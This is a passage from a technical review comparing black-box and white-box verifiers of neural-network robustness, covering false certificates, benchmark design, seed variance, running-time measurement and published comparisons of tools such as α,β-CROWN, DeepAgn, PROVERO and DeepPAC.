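Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees. One applies the sampling bound to every neuron and covers a chosen share of the perturbation set. It makes no assumption about the network, but it needs many samples. For the bias-field networks, which have about 45,000 neurons, the formula requires about 69 million samples per neuron to cover 99% of the perturbation set with 99% confidence.

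The other guarantee covers the whole set. It uses extreme value theory to calculate the safety margin from the gaps between the most extreme samples, so it depends on the same kind of assumption as CLEVER and Vood. If each limit is wrong with probability at most $p$, the probability that any limit is wrong in a network with $m$ neurons is at most $2mp$. In a test of the margin's size, the team set $p$ to 0.01, which gives 99% confidence for a single limit. A network with 1,000 neurons would need a $p$ of 0.000005 to reach 99% confidence overall, and the margin would be about 2,000 times as wide.

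Another reason to doubt the 99% is that random images from a pixel ball can fall far short of a neuron's true limits. A neuron in a fully connected first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, like the score in the earlier attack example. If its weights have equal size, 350,000 random images from a CIFAR-10 ball reach about 4.6 standard deviations from the centre, while the true limits are at 96. Adding a margin of around 10%, the typical size in the team's test, hardly narrows the gap. The method is more plausible for perturbations with few parameters. The bias-field benchmark has 16, which would put the true limits of such a neuron at 6.9 standard deviations.

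Wrong limits for hidden neurons can still give a correct final bound, because the relaxation is loose elsewhere and its last step still covers the entire ball. On one digit classifier, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact output ranges for one perturbed image, and PT-LiRPA's bounds contained all ten. But when they applied sampling and the margin directly to the output of the two-input network, they got an upper limit of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89.

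## How accuracy and running time are measured

For each input, a verifier certifies the property, finds a counterexample or leaves the case undecided. The simplest accuracy measure is the share of test inputs it certifies. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of α,β-CROWN on a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, where each pixel could change by up to 0.026. The verifier certified the label for 40 of 100 images. The network misclassified one image before any change, and attacks found counterexamples for nine others, which left 50 undecided.

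The true share of robust images therefore lies between 40% and 90%. The difference, often called the gap between the certificate and the best attack, is the share of images left undecided. A tighter verifier raises the lower limit, and a stronger attack lowers the upper one.

For a detector, the certified rate also depends on which inputs are counted. If the threshold rejects 5 of 100 clean in-distribution (ID) images, no verifier can certify the ID property for more than 95. A tool that certifies 60 images then has a rate of 60% if all images are counted, or 63% if only the accepted ones are. The guaranteed AUC of Bitterwolf and colleagues does not require a fixed threshold.

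Other measures describe how close a verifier came to a proof. One is the width of the output range, which is the upper bound minus the lower bound. Liao and colleagues average this width over the neurons of a layer, and also record how far the final bound falls short of proving the property. On one CIFAR-10 image, treating 60 ReLUs exactly instead of 45 reduced the shortfall from 0.384 to 0.315, but the image was still undecided.

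### When a larger radius is worse

The verified radius is the largest perturbation size that a verifier certifies for an input. Suppose a detector gives an unrotated photograph a score of 0.90, the threshold is 0.70, and the score falls by 0.04 per degree of rotation in either direction. The true limit is 5 degrees. Two tools each make one query, at 0 degrees, and divide the margin of 0.20 by a Lipschitz constant:

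| Tool | Constant per degree | Reported radius | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, constant computed from the weights | 0.05 | 4 degrees | yes |
| B, constant estimated from samples | 0.02 | 10 degrees | no |

Tool B's radius is two and a half times as large, but the detector rejects the photograph at 6 degrees, where the score is 0.66. More queries would expose this error but not every error like it.

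A sound verifier's radius never exceeds the true limit, so the larger of two sound radii is closer to it. If a verifier is not sound, a large radius may come from a tight bound or from an underestimated constant. DeepAgn, for example, certified an unsafe radius when its constant was set to 0.1. An attack that succeeds within a certified radius exposes such an error.

An average can hide false certificates. If the true limit is 5 degrees for each of two photographs and a tool reports 2 degrees for one and 8 for the other, its average is correct but the 8-degree certificate is false. The share of inputs certified can also mislead, since an unsound tool can raise it by certifying inputs that fail.

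### Counting false certificates

Testers can count false certificates only on inputs for which they know the right answer, and the verification competition usually lacks such inputs. In 2023, no participant found a counterexample in a set of vision-transformer problems, and the verifier Marabou reported proving every property. The organisers later found these proofs unsound (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

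On a small network, a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can supply the exact answer. It gives every unstable ReLU a variable that is 0 if the ReLU's input is negative and 1 if it is positive, so it represents the network without relaxation. Running time rises steeply with network size. On the 500-neuron digit classifier, Liao and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 seconds per image for a full MILP, which certified only 40% of the images and took 6,100 seconds on average.

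Zhou and colleagues instead built a benchmark with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside the perturbation sets while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a point only if PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a collection of other attacks all failed to find it. This left 206 counterexamples. On two of the networks, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps to explain why attacks missed them. The benchmark also includes ordinary cases, so that developers cannot assume that every property is false.

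Any certificate for one of the 206 cases is false. α,β-CROWN issued ten false certificates when it split on ReLUs and seven when it split the input range. NeuralSAT issued ten and four, respectively. Both tools relied on a library that wrongly treated the windows of an average-pooling layer as never overlapping or leaving gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou issued 29 false certificates, for reasons that remain unclear. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT issued none, but neither could process the transformers.

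These tests covered boxes around inputs with 10 to 75 values, but a similar method would work for rotations. An engineer could train a detector to reject an ID image only when it is rotated by about 3.5 degrees, then check whether a black-box verifier certifies the whole range of rotations. Repeating this with narrower bands of rejected angles would show how narrow a failure has to be before the verifier misses it.

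### The 2026 VeriStress tests

Planted counterexamples test whether a verifier is sound. To find out how many true properties it fails to prove, testers need difficult problems that are known to be safe. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 of these with a framework called VeriStress-GT. It constructs each network around a reason why the label cannot change:

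- **Exact radius.** A MILP finds the smallest change that alters the label of a small network. The test then uses between 50% and 99.99% of that distance.
- **Paired biases.** The correct class's logit is a positive constant plus an average of terms $\mathrm{relu}(s+b) - \mathrm{relu}(s+c)$ with $b > c$. No term can be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately may not detect this. The earlier example $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ has the same difficulty.
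- **Exclusive activations.** Two neurons have inputs that always add up to a positive constant, so at least one is active. Separate bounds allow both to be zero.
- **Corners.** The logits of the wrong classes are convex functions, which reach their maximum at a corner of the perturbation box. Checking every corner settles the question.
- **Constant on the box.** The first layers map the entire box to one point, so whatever follows has a constant output.
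- **Contraction.** Each convolutional block shrinks differences between inputs by a fixed factor, so a simple Lipschitz calculation proves robustness.

Two more groups use attention layers with similar perturbation bounds. The last group uses polynomial networks and places each input just far enough from a known point on the decision boundary. Its labels are less certain than those of the other groups because Troxell and colleagues checked for another part of the boundary inside the box with a local search from 50 starting points, which can miss one.

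The next table gives the number of instances certified and the average time. The limit was 600 seconds, or 360 for the polynomial networks.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 (242 s) | 27 (127 s) | 19 (99 s) |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 (177 s) | 35 (236 s) | 36 (134 s) |
| Exclusive activations | 14 | 13 (70 s) | 6 (510 s) | 14 (21 s) |
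| Corners | 22 | 19 (170 s) | 19 (161 s) | 19 (94 s) |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 (4 s) | 5 (5 s) | 5 (4 s) |
| Contraction | 50 | 50 (61 s) | 50 (232 s) | 50 (4 s) |
| Attention, one dominant key | 18 | 18 (96 s) | 18 (70 s) | unsupported |
| Attention, fixed order | 17 | 17 (138 s) | 17 (140 s) | 17 (6 s) |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 (111 s) | 11 (140 s) | 0 (360 s) |
| All | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 |

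α,β-CROWN left 32 instances undecided, mostly in the exact-radius and paired-bias groups. NeuralSAT did better on the exact-radius networks but failed on more than half of the exclusive-activation ones, all of which PyRAT proved. PyRAT's average of 99 seconds on the exact-radius group is too low for all 12 of its failures to be timeouts, so it must have stopped early on most of them. The ranking might change on other hardware, because the server had 32 processor cores and no GPU, which α,β-CROWN normally uses.

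NeuralSAT also reported two counterexamples that do not exist, and Marabou reported five. Troxell and colleagues trace many such errors to numerical tolerances, which matter when the permitted change is 99.9% of the exact radius. Testing only safe instances cannot reveal false certificates, because every certificate for a safe instance is correct. After raising the permitted change above the exact radius, the team found a bug that made one verifier issue false certificates. When a property could fail in several ways, the verifier checked each in turn but returned only the last result. The OOD property for MSP has this form because any class could exceed the threshold. The developers have fixed the bug.

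### Differences between training runs

Tests on a single trained network can also mislead. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to classify digits. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. They stopped training at 99.4% test accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, allowing five minutes for each property.

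At a pixel radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.057 points. At radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the certified share varied by 22.3 and 20.5 points. It varied less for networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, by 4.9 to 6.3 points at five radii and 11.8 at a sixth.

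Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest improvement in those papers is 9.85 points. The comparison is a useful but indirect warning, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while in many of the papers the networks were trained specifically for robustness, which may reduce the variation. For the Mars networks, the evidence that the standard deviation exceeds 9.85 points is also weak ($p = 0.17$).

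Choosing the best seed does not always help. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher for digits but as low as 0.311 for Mars. With 50 images in each half, a network can easily gain or lose several points by chance.

The number of models needed for a comparison follows from the variation. Suppose two training methods differ by $D$ points on average and each has a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

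$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{D}\right)^2$$

models. For a difference of 10 points, that is 131 models per method with the variation of the digit networks, 22 with the largest variation on Mars, and six with a standard deviation of 6 points.

Comparing verifiers takes fewer models than comparing training methods, because both verifiers can run on the same models and the differences between seeds largely cancel. If the difference between the shares of images two verifiers certify has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across models, testing ten models gives the average difference to within about 3.6 points with 95% confidence. Ten models is therefore a reasonable minimum for comparing verifiers but may be far too few for comparing training methods. Precision also depends on the number of images. When a verifier certifies about half of a random sample of 100 images, the 95% margin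 of error is about 10 points.

### Units of cost

The number of forward queries, each of which scores one input, is a good measure for comparing two black-box verifiers because it does not depend on the hardware. White-box verifiers spend most of their time computing bounds instead, and the time this takes varies widely between methods. A comparison of the two kinds of verifier therefore also has to measure running time in seconds.

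Running time in seconds depends on the machine and on how much of the work can run in parallel. The queries in an even grid are all known in advance, so a GPU can process 64 of them as one batch. In a Piyavskii–Shubert search, each query depends on the scores of the earlier ones, so the queries must run one at a time. If a batch of 64 takes 20 milliseconds and a single query takes 10, a search with five queries takes 50 milliseconds, which is slower than the grid.

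In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues let teams choose between machines that cost the same to rent. One had 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU, while another had 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a GPU with its own 24 GB. The organisers measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjusted the time limits to allow for it. The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours, for instance 3.6 minutes for each of 100 problems. Faster tools earned no bonus, so an answer after one second scored the same as one just before the limit.

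When a tool runs out of memory, it leaves the input undecided. Excluding such inputs from the total makes the tool's accuracy look higher than it is.

Training a network to be verifiable takes extra time only once, unless the engineer retrains the detector. If, for example, certified training takes 20 extra hours and reduces verification from 60 seconds to one second per image, it saves time overall after about 1,220 images. Randomised smoothing needs extra queries for every image it certifies.

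### Averages that leave out timeouts

Running times look shorter if testers average only the solved cases. Troxell and colleagues report both versions for α,β-CROWN on polynomial networks, with five instances per setting and a limit of 300 seconds:

| Setting | Certified | Timeouts | Mean time, all instances | Mean time, certified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 10 | 5 | 0 | 7.9 s | 7.9 s |
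| Degree 18 | 4 | 1 | 68.4 s | 8.5 s |
| Degree 20 | 3 | 2 | 129.1 s | 9.5 s |
| Degree 22 | 2 | 3 | 187.5 s | 8.9 s |
| Degree 10, nearer the boundary | 1 | 4 | 249.0 s | 7.9 s |

All five settings look about equally difficult in the last column because it leaves out the difficult instances. A tool that gives up quickly could look fast for the same reason.

Including timeouts in the average running time is better, but the average then depends on the time limit. If the limit were raised to 600 seconds and the three unsolved instances at degree 22 still timed out, the mean would rise to about 364 seconds without any change in the verifier. The number of instances solved within each of several limits is more informative, because it shows whether extra time helps.

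### Undecided images and seconds together

Liao and colleagues' tool, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. For images still undecided, it solves many small MILPs that treat only a few important ReLUs exactly and relax the rest. This tightens the limits for each neuron, layer by layer. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided and the average time per image. The digit networks are named by their number of layers and neurons per layer.

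| Network | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 57% (6.9 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 50% (6.5 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 63% (7.2 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 56% (6.8 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
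| Digits, 6 × 500 | 53% (6.4 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | too large | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 28% (4.3 s) | 20% (373 s) | too large | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | not reported | 0% (2 s) |

On the first network, a time limit 200 times as long reduced the undecided share by only seven percentage points. The averages include timeouts, since the 50 unsolved images, at 2,000 seconds each, account for 1,000 seconds of the 1,026-second average.

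The table also includes Refined β-CROWN, an older variant that computes exact limits for the early neurons, so Hybrid MILP can be judged more fairly than by comparison with plain α,β-CROWN alone. On the first network, Refined β-CROWN leaves as many images undecided as Hybrid MILP and takes twice as long. Hybrid MILP has a clearer advantage on the deeper digit networks, and it also handles two networks that are too large for Refined β-CROWN. On the convolutional network, Hybrid MILP settles 17% more of the images than α,β-CROWN does with a 10-second limit, but takes almost 100 times as long per image.

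The ResNet in the last row has more than 100,000 ReLUs, but it was the easiest to verify because its designers trained it for that purpose. It classifies only 29% of clean images correctly. Without the accuracy, the undecided share and the time would make it look like the best network in the table.

### A fair test of black-box and white-box verifiers

Both verifiers should check the same trained detectors, preferably ten or more, and the check should include the final score. If an engineer replaces a layer that the white-box tool cannot handle, the black-box tool should also run on the modified detector. Both tools should use the same numerical precision and batch size, because rounding can change the output.

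Testers should give both tools the same perturbation set, including the same interpolation rule and the same treatment of pixels that rotate in from outside the image. A black-box tool that checks rotations and a white-box tool that checks all images within a set pixel distance of the original solve different problems, even if both report a radius. Testers should also fix one detector threshold before the test, for example the one that accepts 95% of clean in-distribution images, and report results for the in-distribution and out-of-distribution properties separately.

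Researchers comparing the running times of a black-box tool and a white-box tool should name the processor, GPU and memory, run both tools at several time limits, and count every timeout, crash and memory failure as undecided. They should also report the time spent estimating a Lipschitz constant or training for verification, and list one-off computation time separately.

The test set should include planted failures and small cases with exact answers, so that testers can count false certificates. How heavily to penalise these is a matter of judgement. Suppose a sound tool certifies 60 of 100 inputs, while an unsound one certifies 80, four of them falsely. The competition's scoring gives 10 points for each correct certificate and deducts 150 for each false one, so the sound tool gets 600 points and the unsound tool gets 160. Ranking the tools by the share of inputs certified would put the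 unsound tool first.

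## What the direct comparisons found

No published comparison of black-box and white-box verifiers meets all the conditions of a fair test. Most comparisons used classifiers instead of OOD detectors, and usually the developers of a black-box tool chose the white-box tool to compare it with. Wenjie Ruan, Vood's corresponding author, also co-wrote the papers on DeepGO, DeepAgn and GeoRobust.

### Networks with two inputs

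In 2018, Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two white-box tools for ReLU networks. Reluplex translates the network into constraints and checks whether an output can pass a given value. SHERLOCK alternates between a gradient search for extreme outputs and a mixed-integer program that checks for more extreme ones. The task was to find the range of one output as two inputs varied from 0 to 10.

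| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 838 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 477.8 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 588.4 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK on average. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the last two networks, where DeepGO was 265 and 39 times as fast. On the other four, it was 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast.

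Ruan and colleagues copied the white-box tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper instead of running the tools themselves. SHERLOCK's developers used a 23-core workstation with 63 GB of memory, while DeepGO ran on a notebook with 16 GB, so the difference in hardware favours the white-box tools. But Ruan and colleagues trained their own six networks on the same data, so the tools apparently analysed networks of the same size with different weights. Reluplex was also at a disadvantage because it answers yes-or-no questions and needed a series of them to find a range.

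DeepGO's ranges may also lack a guarantee, because Ruan and colleagues do not say how they obtained the Lipschitz constant in this test. They offer both a constant computed from the weights and the same sample-based estimate that DeepAgn uses, and ranges based on the estimate are not guaranteed.

A problem with two inputs suits a Lipschitz search very well. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, DeepGO took about as long as an early branch-and-bound verifier and less time than Reluplex and two other tools. The times for those other tools also came from another paper and another computer.

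White-box tools have since become much better at this kind of problem. When α,β-CROWN splits the input box, its linear bounds tighten wherever the network is flat, whereas a search with a single Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest slope everywhere. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that a GPU can process tens of thousands of these parts of the box at once. The 2018 times are therefore a poor guide to which approach would be faster now.

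### Recurrent networks

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepAgn with POPQORN, a white-box verifier from 2019 that unrolls a recurrent network into an ordinary one and encloses its nonlinear steps between planes. Both tools ran on the same PC (Intel i7-4770 processor, 24 GB of memory) and searched for the largest change to an input that leaves the network's label unchanged. The networks read each input as a sequence of frames and were either plain recurrent networks (RNNs) or LSTMs, which multiply signals together to control what they store. The table gives average radii and times for networks with 64 hidden neurons.

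| Network | DeepAgn, radius | DeepAgn, time | POPQORN, radius | POPQORN, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 4 frames | 0.1336 | 254 s | 0.0328 | 1.3 s |
| RNN, 14 frames | 0.3248 | 228 s | 0.2344 | 11.7 s |
| RNN, 28 frames | 0.3551 | 285 s | no result | no result |
| RNN, 56 frames | 0.4369 | 314 s | no result | no result |
| LSTM, 4 frames | 0.3195 | 251 s | 0.0004 | 308 s |
| LSTM, 14 frames | 0.3883 | 382 s | 0.0123 | 401 s |
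| LSTM, 28 frames | 0.6469 | 512 s | 0.0296 | 532 s |
| LSTM, 56 frames | 0.6344 | 492 s | 0.0309 | 557 s |

Which tool is faster depends on the architecture. POPQORN was about 190 times as fast as DeepAgn on the RNN with four frames, but DeepAgn was faster on the LSTMs, by only 4% to 18%. The likely reason is that POPQORN has to enclose each nonlinear function between planes, which is harder for the products of two signals in an LSTM than for the one-variable curves in an RNN. DeepAgn doesn't use the network's internals. The number of hidden neurons made less difference. For RNNs with seven frames and between 16 and 256 hidden neurons, DeepAgn took 118 to 241 seconds and POPQORN took 2 to 4 seconds.

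DeepAgn's radius is larger in every row, by a factor of about 800 on the LSTM with four frames. Zhang and colleagues count this as better accuracy, but a larger radius from an unsound tool can simply be wrong. As a check, the team also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on four networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Network | Attack | DeepAgn | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 4 frames, 32 neurons | 0.842 | 0.619 | 0.018 |
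| RNN, 7 frames, 64 neurons | 0.843 | 0.523 | 0.020 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 32 neurons | 0.621 | 0.322 | 0.008 |
| LSTM, 7 frames, 64 neurons | 0.713 | 0.402 | 0.019 |

DeepAgn's average radius is below the attack's average distance in every row, as it should be. POPQORN's radii are so far below both that they are almost certainly much too conservative, if all three columns describe the same problem. The averages are weak evidence about individual images, though. On the LSTM with four frames, the standard deviation of DeepAgn's radius (0.356) is larger than its mean, so some individual radii could exceed the distance at which the attack succeeded.

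A more serious doubt is whether both tools changed the same input values, which Zhang and colleagues do not state in the main text. Because DeepAgn's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels it may change, it cannot have searched all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit in a few minutes. It probably changed only a few of them, as in the team's other experiments.

If POPQORN had to allow for changes to every pixel, its radius would be smaller than DeepAgn's even if both tools were exact. For example, if a network's margin falls in proportion to the sum of the pixel changes, with equal weights, the safe radius for six pixels is 784/6, or about 131, times the radius for all 784. This factor is larger than the ratio between the two tools' radii in five of the six rows of the first table where both gave a result. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of DeepAgn's advantage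 comes from a better method and how much from an easier problem.

POPQORN's radius is 0.2038 for both the seven-frame RNN with 16 hidden neurons and the one with 256, and its time is shorter for the larger network. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Pixel balls

PROVERO and DeepPAC use random samples, so they can work with balls in which every pixel may change. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) compared PROVERO with ERAN, a white-box toolkit that includes DeepPoly and a related method, DeepZono. PROVERO tests whether the share of images in the ball that change the label is below a threshold $\theta$, within a tolerance $\eta$. Estimating that share directly, with $\eta = 0.001$ and 99% confidence, would take more than 55 million queries per image. PROVERO first runs easier tests for whether the share is far above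 or far below the threshold, and examines the narrow range in between only if those tests are inconclusive. On digit classifiers, it needed about 80,000 queries on average.

With $\theta = 0.0001$, a "yes" from PROVERO means that at most 0.11% of the points in the ball change the label. About 4,200 samples without a failure would establish the same limit with the same confidence. PROVERO's extra queries also guarantee a "yes" in at least 99% of runs when the true share is no more than $\theta$. With only 4,200 samples and a true share of exactly $\theta$ (0.01%), about a third of runs would contain at least one failure.

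ERAN and PROVERO both ran on a V100 GPU. The first set of tests used 33 neural networks that classify digits, with up to 88,500 hidden neurons, 100 images each, and eleven $\ell_\infty$ radii between 0.01 and 0.25. ERAN left more than half of the images undecided at radii above 0.05. PROVERO decided more than 95% of the cases that ERAN left undecided, taking about 30 seconds per image. The second set used five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons. ERAN timed out on all five, while PROVERO gave an answer in more than 98% of cases within its limit of 2,000 seconds.

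The comparison could have used a stronger white-box method. The team ran only DeepZono, because DeepPoly ran out of memory on their machine and the two most precise methods in ERAN take longer. More importantly, the two tools check different properties. ERAN tries to prove that no image in the ball changes the label, while PROVERO allows a small share to do so. Baluta and colleagues therefore describe PROVERO as complementary to ERAN.

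PROVERO's answers can still help rank images by how hard they are to attack. For each image, Baluta and colleagues compared the largest radius at which PROVERO finds the share of failures negligible with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeds. Across 38 networks, the average correlation between the two radii was 0.858. However, a large PROVERO radius does not guarantee that the image is safe from attacks within it.

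In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021), Li, Sun and colleagues ran PROVERO, ERAN, PGD and their own tool, DeepPAC, on 12 digit classifiers. They used ERAN's radius as a lower limit on the true radius and PGD's as an upper limit. In most cases, PROVERO's radius was above 100/255, far beyond the radius at which PGD had found a counterexample. PROVERO's answer was still correct, because the counterexamples occupied too small a share of the ball to affect it.

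DeepPAC makes better use of the same kind of queries. It works in three steps:

1. It samples images from the ball and records how far each wrong class trails the correct one.
2. It fits a linear function to these gaps, together with a margin $\lambda$ that covers the deviations in the samples.
3. It calculates the worst value of the linear function plus $\lambda$ over the whole ball, including corners that random samples never reach.

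In the earlier example, the detector's score changes by a weighted sum of the pixel changes. PROVERO would report the ball as safe, but DeepPAC's linear function would match the score almost exactly and reveal the corner of the ball where the detector fails.

The guarantee still allows exceptions. With a stated confidence $1-\delta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the ball deviates from the linear function by more than $\lambda$. The number of samples must satisfy

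$$K \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of values to fit. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is more than 600,000 samples. DeepPAC reduces the number by estimating all the coefficients roughly and then refitting only the largest ones. With 10,000 samples in the final step, it can refit 42. An attacker can still exploit the remaining 1% of the ball if the network behaves very differently there.

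On the digit classifiers, DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between ERAN's and PGD's. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, ERAN verified almost nothing at radii of 4/255 or more, while DeepPAC reported many more images as robust and stayed below the upper bound set by PGD. This is the best-designed comparison because the tools were tested on the same networks and pixel balls, and the PGD attack provided an upper bound. However, PGD used only 40 steps, and a stronger attack could have lowered that bound. The tests on the small networks compared precision but not running time.

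For larger networks, Li and colleagues used a PC with an i7-8700 processor, a GTX 1660 Ti graphics card and 16 GB of memory. They tested two ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet to resist attacks, at a radius of 4/255:

| Task | Reported robust, first network | Reported robust, second network | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 | about 1,750 s |
| 1,000 classes | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | about 780 s |

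In the ten-class task, PGD found only one counterexample for each network, so it hardly tested DeepPAC's verdicts. DeepPAC took less time with 1,000 classes because it fitted one function to the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, instead of one function for each rival. That gap is less linear, which makes the fit worse and may explain why fewer images passed.

Li and colleagues contrast these times with about 2,200 seconds for PROVERO on ImageNet, but the PROVERO runs used different networks and a faster GPU. They also cite an average of 1,021 seconds for GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. So white-box verification of a medium-sized network was already possible by 2021, though slow.

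### Image transformations

GeoRobust, a black-box tool for transformations such as rotation, is closer to Vood's problem. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes its search for the combination of transformations that harms a classifier most. GeoRobust scales the parameters to a unit cube, repeatedly divides the cube into smaller boxes, and uses a GPU to score many transformed images in parallel. The search builds on a 1993 method by Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman. Like Lera and Sergeyev's 2015 algorithm, it needs no value for the Lipschitz constant, so it converges to the worst combination but cannot produce a certificate by itself.

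White-box tools also depend on how smoothly the image changes. Durand and colleagues found that camera movements can break the Lipschitz condition, because each pixel's original position is a ratio $h_1/h_3$ of two quantities that vary with the movement. If $h_1$ stays at 1 while $h_3$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the position moves from 10 to 100, and it is undefined when $h_3$ is zero. They extended their formula to handle this case. Black-box tools have the same problem, but it may go undetected if they use only the detector's scores.

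The closest thing to a direct comparison of black-box and white-box methods on rotations is the comparison of TSS with DeepG, both run on classifiers. But TSS relies on randomised smoothing, so its results do not show how a Lipschitz search such as Vood's would have performed.

### Comparisons in 2026

The most recent comparison of the two approaches is the 2026 verification competition. In the results that Ladner and colleagues published, the black-box entry, SobolBox, reported about a tenth as many properties as true as α,β-CROWN did. The totals depend partly on how many benchmarks each tool could process, since a tool earns nothing on the others. SobolBox also uses no Lipschitz constant, so its result is weak evidence of how Vood or DeepAgn would do on problems with one to three parameters.

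White-box tools have also caught up in network size. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports tests of α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The paper's technique works out what fixing one neuron implies for others and gives these implications to a logic solver, which helps the verifier avoid unnecessary branches. With this technique, the verifier proved more properties and took less time on average on all four benchmarks. Working out the implications took at most 6% of the running time. The tests used 96 processor cores and an A100 GPU for each benchmark, far more computing power than the PCs that ran DeepGO, DeepAgn and DeepPAC.

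These results show that network size alone no longer rules out white-box verification, though a tool that can run on a large network may still prove little about it. The black-box papers described tighter limits, which was fair when they appeared. Ruan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that constraint-based tools could handle only a few hundred neurons, and Li and colleagues gave a range of hundreds to thousands in 2021.

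### No direct test on an OOD detector

Zhang et al. claim in the abstract of their paper on Vood that it outperforms baseline methods in accuracy and efficiency. The abstract gives no numbers and does not name the baselines. Zhang makes a similar claim in the abstract of the thesis, for all of its verification tools together. The paper's reference list includes DeepPoly, the work on GPU verification and GOOD, but a citation does not show that the team ran a method as a baseline. Zhang et al. also write in the paper's abstract that white-box verifiers could not handle OOD detectors. If that is true, those verifiers could hardly have served as baselines.

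No known published test has run both a black-box and a white-box verifier on the same OOD detector and the same perturbation set, unless one of Vood's baselines was a white-box verifier. Published results for GOOD, ProoD and Vood can't substitute for such a test, because GOOD and ProoD come with white-box certificates for pixel balls, while Vood deals with natural perturbations.

The classifier tests give a rough idea of how long the black-box side of such a test would take. In the PROVERO experiments, one query to an ImageNet network took about 0.003 seconds when the GPU processed queries in batches. At that speed, the earlier rotation example, which needs 2,000 queries with a loose but valid Lipschitz constant, would take six seconds. With three such parameters instead of one, it would need 8 billion queries and take about nine months. It is not known whether a white-box verifier could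 certify the same detector in a comparable time.

The table summarises the tools. The last column gives the largest model from the tests described here, in the units that each team reported.

| Tool | Access | Guarantee | What drives the cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | weights | sound, apart from rounding and bugs; complete for ReLU networks | unstable neurons, or inputs when it splits the input box | 31.6 million parameters |
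| SHERLOCK | weights | output range within a tolerance | neurons and layers | 1,000 neurons in one layer |
| POPQORN | weights | sound but incomplete | type of recurrent network, number of frames | LSTM with 56 frames |
| ERAN (DeepZono) | weights | sound but incomplete | neurons and layers | 88,500 hidden neurons |
| DeepGO | queries and a Lipschitz constant from the weights | sound if the constant is valid | inputs that may change, size of the constant | 19 layers |
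| DeepAgn | queries | depends on an estimated constant | inputs that may change, size of the constant | deep audio network with 8,000 inputs |
| PROVERO | queries | probabilistic, for a share of the ball | threshold, tolerance, time per query | 50 million hidden neurons |
| DeepPAC | queries | probabilistic, for a linear model of the network | coefficients to fit, time per query | ResNet-152, 58 million parameters |
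| Vood | queries | depends on an estimated constant | transformation parameters, size of the constant | not stated in the abstract |
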